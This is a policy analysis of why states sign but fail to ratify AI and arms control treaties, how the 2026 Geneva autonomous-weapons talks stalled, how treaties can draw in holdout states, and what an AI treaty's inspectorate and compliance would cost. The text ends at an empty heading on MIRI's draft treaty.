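The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh offers two other reasons, reported in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Ratification may require a parliamentary decision, a legal review and new laws, while governments already get some of the credit for supporting the convention when they sign it. Governments may also be wary of the regular conferences that the parties would hold after the convention enters into force, to interpret the text and monitor how states apply it. The conferences couldn't punish anyone, but over time they could create shared expectations that leave governments less freedom to write their own AI rules.

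The EU's experience supports the first explanation. The EU had already passed the AI Act, so it had a law through which to carry out the convention. The European Parliament also gave its consent with 72% of votes in favour, counting abstentions in the total, which was enough to meet even a two-thirds rule.

Part of the delay may be normal. The Council's convention on cybercrime, which opened in 2001, also needed five ratifications and took about two years and seven months to enter into force. To match that pace, the AI convention would need its four missing ratifications by the end of December 2026. The AI convention is running late, but it is too early to say that the signatories have abandoned it.

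### What 128 arms control agreements show

In April 2026, during a two-day research event at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for the causes of unratified signatures in a database of 128 arms control agreements. They compared each agreement's ratification gap with features of its design, including whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes and whether it was between two states or many. They also considered how intrusive its verification was, which they measured by counting verification mechanisms.

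None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak. A handful of agreements accounted for most of the gap. The table lists the best-known cases and adds the AI convention, which was not in the study.

| Agreement | Gap in the study | Gap from other counts |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | 25% (33 states) | 17% (25 of 143, newer UN records) |
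| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 28% | 22% (21 of 95, newer UN records) |
| Outer Space Treaty | 27% | – |
| Iran nuclear deal | 100%, by design | – |
| Council of Europe AI convention | – | 95% (20 of 21, October 2026) |

The AI convention's poor ratification figure isn't fairly comparable with those of the Arms Trade Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. Those treaties opened in 2013 and 1967, so their signatories have had far longer to ratify.

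Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that domestic politics probably explains more than an agreement's design does. They acknowledge that they base this on earlier research and individual cases rather than on their data, which can't establish it. The data are also limited as evidence about design, because the database contains agreements that governments reached, and governments rarely reach one that they expect people at home to reject. Putnam notes that expected rejection can end negotiations before any formal vote.

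For example, suppose negotiators discuss 50 agreements with light inspections and 50 with intrusive ones. Governments sign 40 of the first kind and 10 of the second, and in both groups 20% of signatories fail to ratify. A researcher who studied only the signed agreements would find no link between inspections and failure to ratify, and would miss that intrusive inspections had cut the chance of reaching an agreement from 80% to 20%.

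Disagreement over inspections helped prevent agreement on a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, and talks on a verification protocol for biological weapons failed in 2001. States never signed either proposal, so neither could have a gap between signature and ratification.

The number of mechanisms is also a rough measure of intrusiveness, because three exchanges of paperwork may expose less than one visit to a laboratory. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that there is no effect, especially when most agreements have a small gap, which leaves little variation to explain.

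The study suggests that once governments have signed a treaty, the checks they accepted in it are unlikely to be the main reason they fail to ratify it. This doesn't mean that negotiators could add much stricter inspections to an AI treaty without losing signatories.

### Lobbying, public opinion and elections

A few companies would bear most of the cost of a limit on frontier AI, while everyone would share the benefits. Suppose a treaty costs one developer $10 billion and gives each of 300 million Americans extra safety worth $50. The total benefit is $15 billion, so the treaty is worth having. But the developer has a strong reason to lobby against it because it would lose $10 billion, while few people will call their senator about $50. Putnam expects the groups with the most at stake to have special influence in cases like this.

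AI companies already lobby against regulation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay its AI Act, and that Meta withheld a model from the EU. They also point out that a company, unlike an army, can threaten to move to a country with weaker rules. This evidence concerns domestic law and doesn't show that lobbying has stopped any state from ratifying the AI convention. A treaty with a compute threshold would affect the largest developers much more directly, so we should expect them to take more interest in it.

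Companies wouldn't all take the same side on ratification, and some have signed the voluntary Paris Call. A developer that wanted to slow down might prefer a binding treaty, because its competitors would have to slow down too. Chip companies would have less to gain, since most limits on training would reduce their sales. Statements of support are a poor guide to what companies will do. Companies met, on average, only 53% of the voluntary AI commitments they had made to the White House, according to an assessment cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

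Governments can sometimes win the support they lack by offering concessions. The Carter administration offered public works projects to help win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal. Putnam advises judging such a concession by the votes it changes, not by its value to the whole country. Promising cheaper access to chips for universities in a wavering senator's state might do more to get an AI treaty ratified than a larger benefit to people who already support it.

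Public support doesn't guarantee ratification either. In *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (International Information Programs, 1999), Gore claimed that the treaty had "the overwhelming support of the American people". He was hardly a neutral judge, but if he was right, the Senate rejected the treaty despite that support. Publicity can even make approval harder, because it often draws in people who would lose little if the talks failed. President Woodrow Wilson toured the country in 1919 to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate still rejected it.

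The longer a state takes to ratify a treaty, the more likely it is that an election will bring in a government that opposes it. If the chance of this is 15% each year, it rises to about 28% over two years and 56% over five. The United States signed the AI convention under Biden, two months before Trump won the election. Trump's administration opposes global governance of AI, so it is unlikely to make the convention a priority.

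A later government can also ratify a treaty that an earlier one signed. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988. The ban on genocide still made sense after 40 years, but a compute threshold in an AI treaty would probably be out of date much sooner.

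## What negotiators can do about states that stay out

Domestic opposition can stop a government from ratifying a finished treaty, and in a forum that works by consensus, a single government can keep a treaty from being written at all. Russia nearly did this in Geneva in November 2026.

### The Geneva conference on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and they last banned a type of weapon, blinding lasers, in 1995. For more than ten years they have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing negotiations at the 2021 review conference (*Killer Robots*,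 2021).

By 2026 most parties wanted a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 70 in favour of negotiations. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China was among nine states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*.

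The conference opened on 16 November. Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This blocked the agenda, so the delegates met informally behind closed doors. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia had made the same objection two years earlier.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The table shows what happened to his proposal during the week, based mostly on *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

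| Stage | Task for the parties | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's proposal | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood | Probably |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | In part |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Left open |
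| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Left open |

Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its chief delegate is said to have claimed that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The other delegations had no way to check this. Putnam describes this sort of claim, in which a negotiator gains an advantage by not being free to concede.

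Supporters of a treaty had already conceded the most important point before Russia's last objections, since the 2:00 text no longer promised binding rules. The United States opposed such rules too. A group of government experts will now develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but any party can still block the result.

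Thöni called the outcome a "significant achievement". It does go slightly further than the experts' previous mandate. They were previously asked to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), and must now produce the instrument itself.

A binding protocol would not have bound Russia, because each CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it. Russia may still have had reason to block one, because other governments could have used it to judge Russian weapons and its rules might eventually have become customary law.

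### Who opposed what in Geneva

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The three argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. Diplomats said American delegates looked for a text that everyone could accept, but accused Russia of acting in bad faith, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian story.

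China is harder to classify. In 2021 it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It abstained in October 2026, and in Geneva it expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, according to Antena 3. These positions are compatible. While Russia and the United States were blocking a binding text, China didn't have to reveal whether it would accept one.

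Reports conflict on whether the large European countries support binding rules. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists France and Germany among at least 50 states that wanted a strict timetable for such rules, while Antena 3 lists them, with Britain, among the opponents of new binding law. Reuters reports a position in between, quoting a Human Rights Watch official who said the three countries proposed negotiations without settling whether the result would be legally binding.

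Germany's own account fits the Reuters version best. Its foreign ministry said it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus, but did not rule out supporting a different mandate, according to HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Austria, Belgium and Ireland went further. They joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules to limit the weapons, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

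### Why treaties with many members often achieve little

Without the consensus rule, the willing states could have written a treaty, but the unwilling ones would still have had no reason to join it. Because no world government can force states to join, the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that enforce themselves, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. His *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such a treaty can attract many members mainly when cooperating achieves little more than states would achieve by acting alone.

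Suppose ten identical countries are considering a strict safety measure. Each country that adopts it loses 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. No country would adopt it alone. Three treaty members would each gain 9 and lose 10, so they wouldn't adopt it either. Four would each gain 12 and lose 10, for a net gain of 2.

Those four would stay together, because if one left, the other three would stop and everyone's benefit would disappear. But a fifth country has no reason to join, because it gets 12 for free outside the treaty and would get only 5 inside it (a benefit of 15 minus the cost of 10). The treaty therefore stops at four members, although each country would gain 20 if all ten joined.

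Now suppose a mild measure costs each country that adopts it 1, and each adoption gives every country 0.11. Nine members would each get 0.99, slightly less than their cost, so the treaty needs all ten countries. Every country joins because it knows the treaty would collapse without it.

| Measure | Stable membership | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
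| Strict | 4 of 10 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| Mild | 10 of 10 | 0.1 | – | 1 |

Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) calls these two kinds of agreement "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow". A treaty that is both broad and deep is hard to sustain because its members can't credibly threaten to abandon it if one leaves. If nine of ten members would still gain a lot by continuing, the tenth can leave and expect them to continue.

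Frontier AI differs from the example in two ways that help negotiators. First, a few countries matter far more than the rest, so a narrow treaty could cover most of the danger. Second, if any one country in the race could cause a disaster, restraint may be worth little until they all stop racing. In that case, as in the payoff example with a shared danger, a major AI state may want to join once it trusts the others to comply. A country with a small AI industry still has the usual temptation to free-ride.

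### Leaving the consensus forum

When CCW talks in the mid-1990s failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write one elsewhere. They finished the treaty in 1997, and more than 120 governments signed it that December. Norway led a similar process that produced a ban on cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases, the organisers could invite governments that shared their aim, and no opponent had a veto. After the Geneva conference, some campaigners want to do the same for autonomous weapons.

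The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. A treaty can still influence states outside it. WGCU notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. But that influence has limits. In 2024 the United States gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined.

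The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 shows the weakness most clearly. Without any nuclear-armed members, it has not directly removed a single warhead.

A country that destroys its landmines makes its own people safer whatever Russia does. Countries without frontier AI would gain much less by agreeing only among themselves to limit frontier training. Negotiating outside the consensus forum is therefore more promising for rules on rights, incident reporting or some autonomous weapons than for limits on frontier models.

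### Starting with the states that matter

Negotiators can also begin with the few states whose participation is essential and invite others later. In July 1963, after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 100 other states signed within months. France and China refused, and China carried out its last atmospheric test in 1980.

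For frontier AI, the first group would have to include the United States and China. Including the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would also help, because they supply advanced chips or the machines and materials to make them. A group this small could work quickly and in private, but either of the two main rivals could block the treaty by staying out.

A small group may also need to grow quickly. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves each year. A training run that now takes 100,000 chips for a month would take about 3,100 chips after five years, and many more countries could afford it. The founders would then need to bring in governments that had no part in writing the rules, or lower the compute threshold and monitor far more data centres.

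### Requiring a minimum number of members

A treaty can reassure its first members by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. A state that ratifies early then doesn't risk being the only one bound by the treaty. Members could still cheat after it takes effect, so they would need verification.

Choosing which ratifications to require is difficult. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until it is ratified by all 44 states it names, which had nuclear reactors and took part in the negotiations. Nine have not ratified: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia (which withdrew its ratification in 2023) and the United States. So the treaty is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature, even though more than 170 states have ratified it.

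India had already tried to block this treaty during the negotiations, which required consensus. Australia got around India's veto by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the text still listed India among the 44, so the clause gave India a second veto. The treaty may have had some influence anyway, since North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

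Negotiators can let a treaty take effect once states that account for a set share of the activity have ratified it, instead of naming states that must ratify. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

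An AI treaty could take effect once the countries that have ratified it hold a set share of the world's AI computing power. Suppose the United States had 70%, China 15% and everyone else 15%. A threshold of 80% would make American ratification essential but not Chinese, while 90% would require both. The United States would presumably insist on the higher figure. Giving each country a veto would do little harm, because a limit on frontier training would fail anyway if either stayed out. Requiring another 42 countries to ratify would be a mistake.

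### Restricting trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. Members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and buying some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's limits. Every UN member state eventually joined.

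In the ten-country example, a country that stays out of the strict treaty saves the cost of 10 and loses the benefit of 3 from its own restraint, so it is 7 better off outside as long as the others keep to the treaty. If exclusion from trade would cost it more than 7, it would do better to join, and all ten could end up inside.

Restricting trade with states that stay out won't work if too few states have joined, because outsiders can trade with one another. Barrett's *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) therefore pairs trade restrictions with a minimum number of members. Members must also be willing to lose sales themselves, or outsiders will expect them to drop the restrictions.

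Advanced chips are the obvious good for members of an AI treaty to withhold from states that stay out. A country without its own supply would struggle to train a frontier model if every producer refused to sell to it, and a joint refusal is easier to organise because few plants make these chips. Members could also stop outsiders from renting chips through cloud services.

The threat would be weakest against China. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it can't use those restrictions as a new threat. China is also building its own chip supply, and Dodge and Hochberg expect foreign control over that supply to weaken within years. American companies design the leading chips, so neither China nor companies in any other country can punish the United States with a chip embargo unless the foreign manufacturers cooperate. Trade restrictions are unlikely to force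 either country to join a treaty, but they could help the two countries spread one they had already agreed on.

### Paying states to join

The ozone treaty also offered money. In 1990 its parties created a fund through which richer countries paid developing countries' extra costs of replacing the chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. It is hard to tell how much the fund influenced their decisions, since the trade restrictions and the arrival of substitutes also encouraged countries to join.

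In the example, a fifth country would lose 7 by joining the strict treaty, while the four existing members would gain 3 each. If each member paid the newcomer 2, all five countries would be 1 better off than if it had stayed out. But any of the original four could then do still better by leaving while the others kept to the treaty. Payments therefore work best if the members that pay are already firmly committed.

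Negotiators could offer most countries access to advanced models, computing power or help with using AI in public services. These countries would have to trust the providers not to withdraw it later. For China, the most valuable offer might be lifting American chip restrictions. But the chips could help China if the treaty collapsed, and American opponents of a treaty would probably object that the offer rewards a rival by helping it catch up. The chips could go to jointly monitored data centres, although China might not want to depend on equipment that the United States could inspect or disable.

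Payments can also reward threats. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and help in obtaining two nuclear power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The agreement stopped plutonium production for about eight years, then collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. If an AI treaty paid countries for cancelling large training projects, some might announce projects only to get paid for stopping. Paying countries to join, on the same terms for all those with similar resources, would reduce this temptation.

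### Asking for less at first

The Kyoto Protocol gave industrialised countries binding emission targets and gave developing countries none. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 to oppose any such treaty that set no new commitments for developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 required much less. Each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal obligation to reach the target. Almost every country joined, including China and the United States. Together, the targets are far too weak to meet the agreement's goals for limiting global warming. Even with such low demands, the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

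A modest agreement can lead to a stronger one. The first ozone convention, in 1985, set no limits and mainly committed its parties to cooperate on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out. Stronger evidence of damage and better substitutes made each step easier.

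On AI, the two governments could start by exchanging warnings about incidents, then adopt Daley's proposal to declare large training runs. These steps would create working contacts between them and let them test monitoring methods. Governments might accept the steps because they would not slow anyone's AI development, but for the same reason they would be insufficient if the danger were urgent.

Negotiators can set a timetable for moving on to limits, but it achieves little if one state can block every later step, as the new Geneva mandate shows. The ozone treaty lets a two-thirds majority tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the tighter limits bind every party. The United States would be very unlikely to accept that rule for AI. It might accept a first treaty that expired after two years. Both governments would then have to decide whether to go further, though they could also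 let the treaty lapse.

### Non-parties in MIRI's draft treaty

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, combined several of these remedies in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit AI training and some research, invite other countries to join, and keep advanced chips away from those that refused.

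MIRI recognises that non-parties would be a burden on the early members. Members could inspect one another's data centres, but would have to monitor outsiders through satellites, intelligence and records of chip sales. While there were few members, they would have to monitor much of the world this way. Each new member would open its own sites to inspection and could share the work, so the burden would fall as more states joined. That also gives a hesitant government a reason to wait while others do the monitoring in the hardest years.

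Besides trade measures, the draft would let members take "protective actions" if there were credible evidence that any country, member or not, was working towards superintelligence. Sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or destroy its hardware with military force.

Such an attack could start the kind of war the treaty is partly meant to prevent, especially if the outsider had nuclear weapons. It would also have a weak legal basis. The outsider would not have broken any promise, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Russia could veto that authorisation if it were the outsider. The coalition could claim self-defence, but many governments would reject the claim if it rested on a forecast about a model that did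 not yet exist.

MIRI's case for force depends on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of causing a global disaster, and an attack on it has a 10% chance of starting a war one-quarter as bad. The expected loss from the war is then half the expected loss from the project. An attack certain to stop the project would be worth the risk, but one with a 50% chance of stopping it would be no better than doing nothing. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% would oppose even an attack certain to succeed.

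If a threat deterred the project, nobody would have to carry it out, so this choice would not arise. The threat would be most believable against a country with few chips and a weak army. It would be much less believable against Russia, and neither the United States nor China could safely use it to force the other into the coalition.

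## What an AI treaty costs to negotiate and run

An AI treaty would cost something to write and run even if every important state were willing to join it. The five main kinds of cost fall on different groups, so a treaty that is cheap for governments may be very expensive for AI companies.

| Cost | What it includes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Delegations, meetings, experts and time | Governments |
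| International secretariat | Staff, inspectors and equipment | Member states, through yearly contributions |
| National implementation | New laws, a national office and enforcement | Each state's taxpayers |
| Company compliance | Reports, security and interrupted work | AI developers and data-centre owners, and partly their customers |
| Forgone benefits | The gains a state gives up by limiting its AI | Users, investors, researchers and armed forces |

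Governments publish figures for much of the first two costs, but those two are probably the smallest of the five for any treaty that limits frontier AI. Inspections may also expose secrets, a real loss that is very hard to express in money.

### Meetings and delegations

The UN talks on autonomous weapons give an idea of what meetings cost. Ten days of expert meetings in 2026 would cost $325,400 and 20 days would cost $560,000, according to UNODA's *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025). Each extra day therefore adds about $23,000.

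The parties chose ten days. They also budgeted $99,400 for a three-day preparatory meeting, according to UNODA (2025). UNODA's *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025) lists another $299,100 for the November review conference and $620,900 for the convention's permanent support staff. The total is about $1.3 million, or roughly $10,500 for each of the 128 parties if they shared it equally. Some of this money pays for work on other weapons.

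Anews reported that the November conference gave the experts two more years. The conference also approved a cost estimate for their 2027 meetings, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). Meeting for 20 days in both 2027 and 2028 would cost $1.12 million at 2026 prices.

These estimates leave out what governments spend on their own delegations. Suppose each of the 128 parties sends three people who each spend 10 days in meetings and 20 days preparing, at a cost of $500 per person per day. The delegations would cost $5.8 million a year, about 18 times the UN's charge for the expert meetings. Most of this cost never appears in a treaty's budget because ministries pay it as ordinary salaries.

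### Why small delegations bear a heavier burden

Treaty talks take up a larger share of a small country's diplomatic staff time, because meetings last as long for a small country as for a large one. Suppose AI talks take 40 days of meetings a year and another 40 days of preparation. Two arms control diplomats work about 440 days a year between them, so a ministry that has only two and sends one uses 18% of their time. A ministry with 50 such diplomats could send five and use less than 4%. The larger team could also include a lawyer, an engineer and a military officer, and cover several working groups at once.

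Other negotiations need the same people. In 2026, the Arms Trade Treaty conference, the autonomous weapons meeting and the preparations for the review conference took place in three consecutive weeks in Geneva, according to the calendar of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Two weeks of meetings under the weapons convention followed in November. A UN group on preventing an arms race began work the Monday after they ended, according to the International Peace Bureau's *International Disarmament Meetings and Key Dates*.

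The parties to the convention struggled to find someone to chair their annual meeting in 2025. That September, all three regional groups said they had no candidate, according to UNODA's *Final report* (2025). A Ugandan diplomat later agreed to chair it on the understanding that it would last one day instead of three. The meeting took 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and 85 of the 128 parties took part. Besides lacking time, diplomats may have been reluctant to chair a forum that rarely agrees on anything.

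A fund called the CCW Sponsorship Programme helps poorer countries send delegates. Such a fund can pay for flights, but it doesn't give a ministry another diplomat or an AI expert.

Time spent on AI also has an opportunity cost, because diplomats could have used it for other work. The autonomous weapons group meets for ten days a year, or 100 days in a decade. That is more than the entire four-year effort now under way to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which had used 50 days on substance and had ten left, according to CBW Events (2026). Diplomats wouldn't necessarily have achieved more by working on biological weapons instead, because those talks have political obstacles too. The loss is greatest when another negotiation is close to success and lacks only the people to finish it.

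### How long negotiations take

| Negotiation | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | In force since 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 to 1996, after two decades of technical work | Not in force |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 2022 to 2025, with an annex left for later | Not open for signature when adopted |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2022 to 2024, after a feasibility study | Four ratifications short in October 2026 |
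| Autonomous weapons | Informal meetings from 2014; text due by 2028 | Legal force undecided |

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement is a recent example of how costs can continue after governments adopt a text. WHO members decided to negotiate it in December 2021 and aimed to finish by May 2024, but they needed 13 formal rounds and didn't adopt it until May 2025. The United States left the negotiations before the end, after taking part for almost three years.

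Negotiators had also left the hardest bargain to a later annex. Countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and in return participating drug companies would give the WHO access to about a fifth of the vaccines, tests and treatments they made during a pandemic. States can't sign the agreement until WHO members adopt the annex, which was due in May 2026. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

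An AI treaty could similarly start with general duties and leave its compute threshold and inspection rules to an annex. Governments could announce an early success, but they would still have to negotiate the annex, which is the difficult part.

Delay is a particular problem for AI treaties because the technology changes during the talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold during three years of talks. A threshold set at 10²⁶ operations on the first day would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ by the last day to cover the same capability.

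### What existing inspectorates cost

Inspections cost much more than meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, which check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget for 2026* puts the regular budget for safeguards at about €172 million. That is 39% of the agency's €442 million regular budget, as given in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*. Including voluntary contributions and other money, the agency expects to have €759 million in total.

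The IAEA says it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 190 states in 2024. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. heise online puts the number of inspectors at 350.

The table compares this work with two other organisations. The figures for those two are rounded and recent.

| Organisation | Annual budget | Staff | Main work |
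|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | About €172 million | About 350 inspectors, plus support staff | Inspecting nuclear sites |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | About €85 million | About 500 in total | Inspecting chemical plants and investigating alleged attacks |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | About $130 million | About 300 in total | Running a worldwide network of sensors |

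An AI inspectorate would resemble the first two more closely than the third, because no sensor can detect a training run from another country the way a seismic station can detect a nuclear explosion.

The IAEA spends about $14,000 on safeguards (at $1.15 to the euro) for each day an inspector is in the field. Most of this goes to expenses other than the inspector's pay for that day, including laboratories, cameras, data analysis and the time inspectors spend at headquarters. Inspectors average about 40 days a year in the field.

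### Contributions and arrears

Member states usually share these costs by a formula. The UN scale, which other organisations adapt, depends mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and indebted countries. The United States pays the maximum of 22%, China pays about 20%, and some countries pay the minimum of 0.001%. The IAEA calculates contributions to safeguards separately, so that some members, mostly poorer ones, pay less towards inspections.

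Member states don't always pay their contributions. The IAEA was still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of its regular budget contributions for 2025, and the EU warned of "a serious liquidity risk" in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The unpaid amount equals 72% of a year's safeguards budget.

The UN was $1.586 billion short in December 2025, and its $3.45 billion budget for 2026 cuts 2,900 posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*. The autonomous weapons talks are also short of money, on a smaller scale. Their parties agreed to the 2026 meetings "subject to available resources" and urged one another to pay what they owed.

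Unpaid dues would be more dangerous for an AI treaty than for most others, because the countries that paid the most would also have the most for inspectors to check. The United States or China could weaken inspections by paying late and blame the delay on its legislature or a budget dispute. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring members to pay a year in advance or by building up a reserve before inspections begin.

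### An illustrative budget for an AI inspectorate

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors check the declarations at 100 large data centres. The IAEA's costs give a rough idea of the budget.

| Item | Assumption | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Four visits to each site, with four inspectors for five days: 8,000 inspector-days at $14,000 | $112 million |
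| Higher pay | 200 inspectors, each paid $200,000 more than a nuclear inspector | $40 million |
| Technical research | A centre about the size of Britain's AI Security Institute | $90 million |
| Meetings of members | Somewhat more than the autonomous weapons talks | $3 million |
| **Total** | | **$245 million** |

The total is more than the IAEA spends on safeguards, although the AI inspectorate would visit far fewer sites. Nuclear inspectors have had decades to develop their instruments, but an AI inspectorate would have to pay for much of its research at the start. Halving the number of visits would save $76 million, and doubling the number of sites would add $152 million.

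On the UN scale, the United States would pay about $54 million, China $49 million and the smallest contributors about $2,500 each. The smallest contributors would spend more on sending a delegate to meetings than on the inspectorate. Negotiators could instead charge members by their share of AI computing power. If the United States had 70% of it, its contribution would rise to about $172 million. This formula would be fairer to countries without frontier AI, but it would give American opponents of the treaty another argument.

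If a third of the contributions didn't arrive, the inspectorate would be $82 million short, which is almost three-quarters of what it needs for inspections.

### National agencies and companies

Each government would also have to carry out the treaty at home. A state with many large data centres would need officials to collect declarations, check them and punish companies that lied. A state without any might need only a law and a contact person.

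Some countries already have institutes that test AI models. Britain's has received about £66 million a year, Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress provided $10 million for the American one in 2024. These institutes could do some of the treaty's technical work, which would reduce the extra cost for governments that have one. But none of the three budgets was meant to pay for inspecting every large data centre in the country.

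For companies, the cost depends heavily on whether inspections interrupt their work. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each worth $2.50 an hour, loses $6 million each day it is idle. If each of the four yearly visits stopped work for a day, ten such data centres would lose $240 million a year, about as much as the whole inspectorate would cost. A monitoring device that worked without stopping the chips could therefore be worth buying even at $500 per chip. It would cost $50 million per data centre and pay for itself in about two years.

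Companies would also have to prepare reports and protect their secrets from inspectors. Large developers might bear the cost more easily than small ones because they have more revenue to cover it. A high compute threshold would avoid much of this unfairness, because small developers would rarely reach it.

### Forgone benefits

States would probably lose few of AI's benefits under a treaty that only makes them declare training runs. Stopping large runs, however, could delay better medicines, cheaper software and new military systems.

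Delaying better models could cost far more than inspection. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so if better models would have raised output by 0.1%, a one-year delay would cost $120 billion, almost 500 times the illustrative inspectorate's budget. If new models would have raised output by a further 0.1% each year, a ten-year halt would cost $6.6 trillion in total, even if the economy did not otherwise grow.

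Both figures depend entirely on the assumed 0.1%, and nobody knows the right number. Some of the economic gains from AI come from people learning to use existing models, which a limit on training would not prevent. A delay is also not always a permanent loss, since a medicine that arrives five years late still helps later patients, though some people it would have saved will have died.

The military cost of restraint, as in the two-state example, depends mainly on whether rivals hold back too.

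### The duties in MIRI's draft treaty

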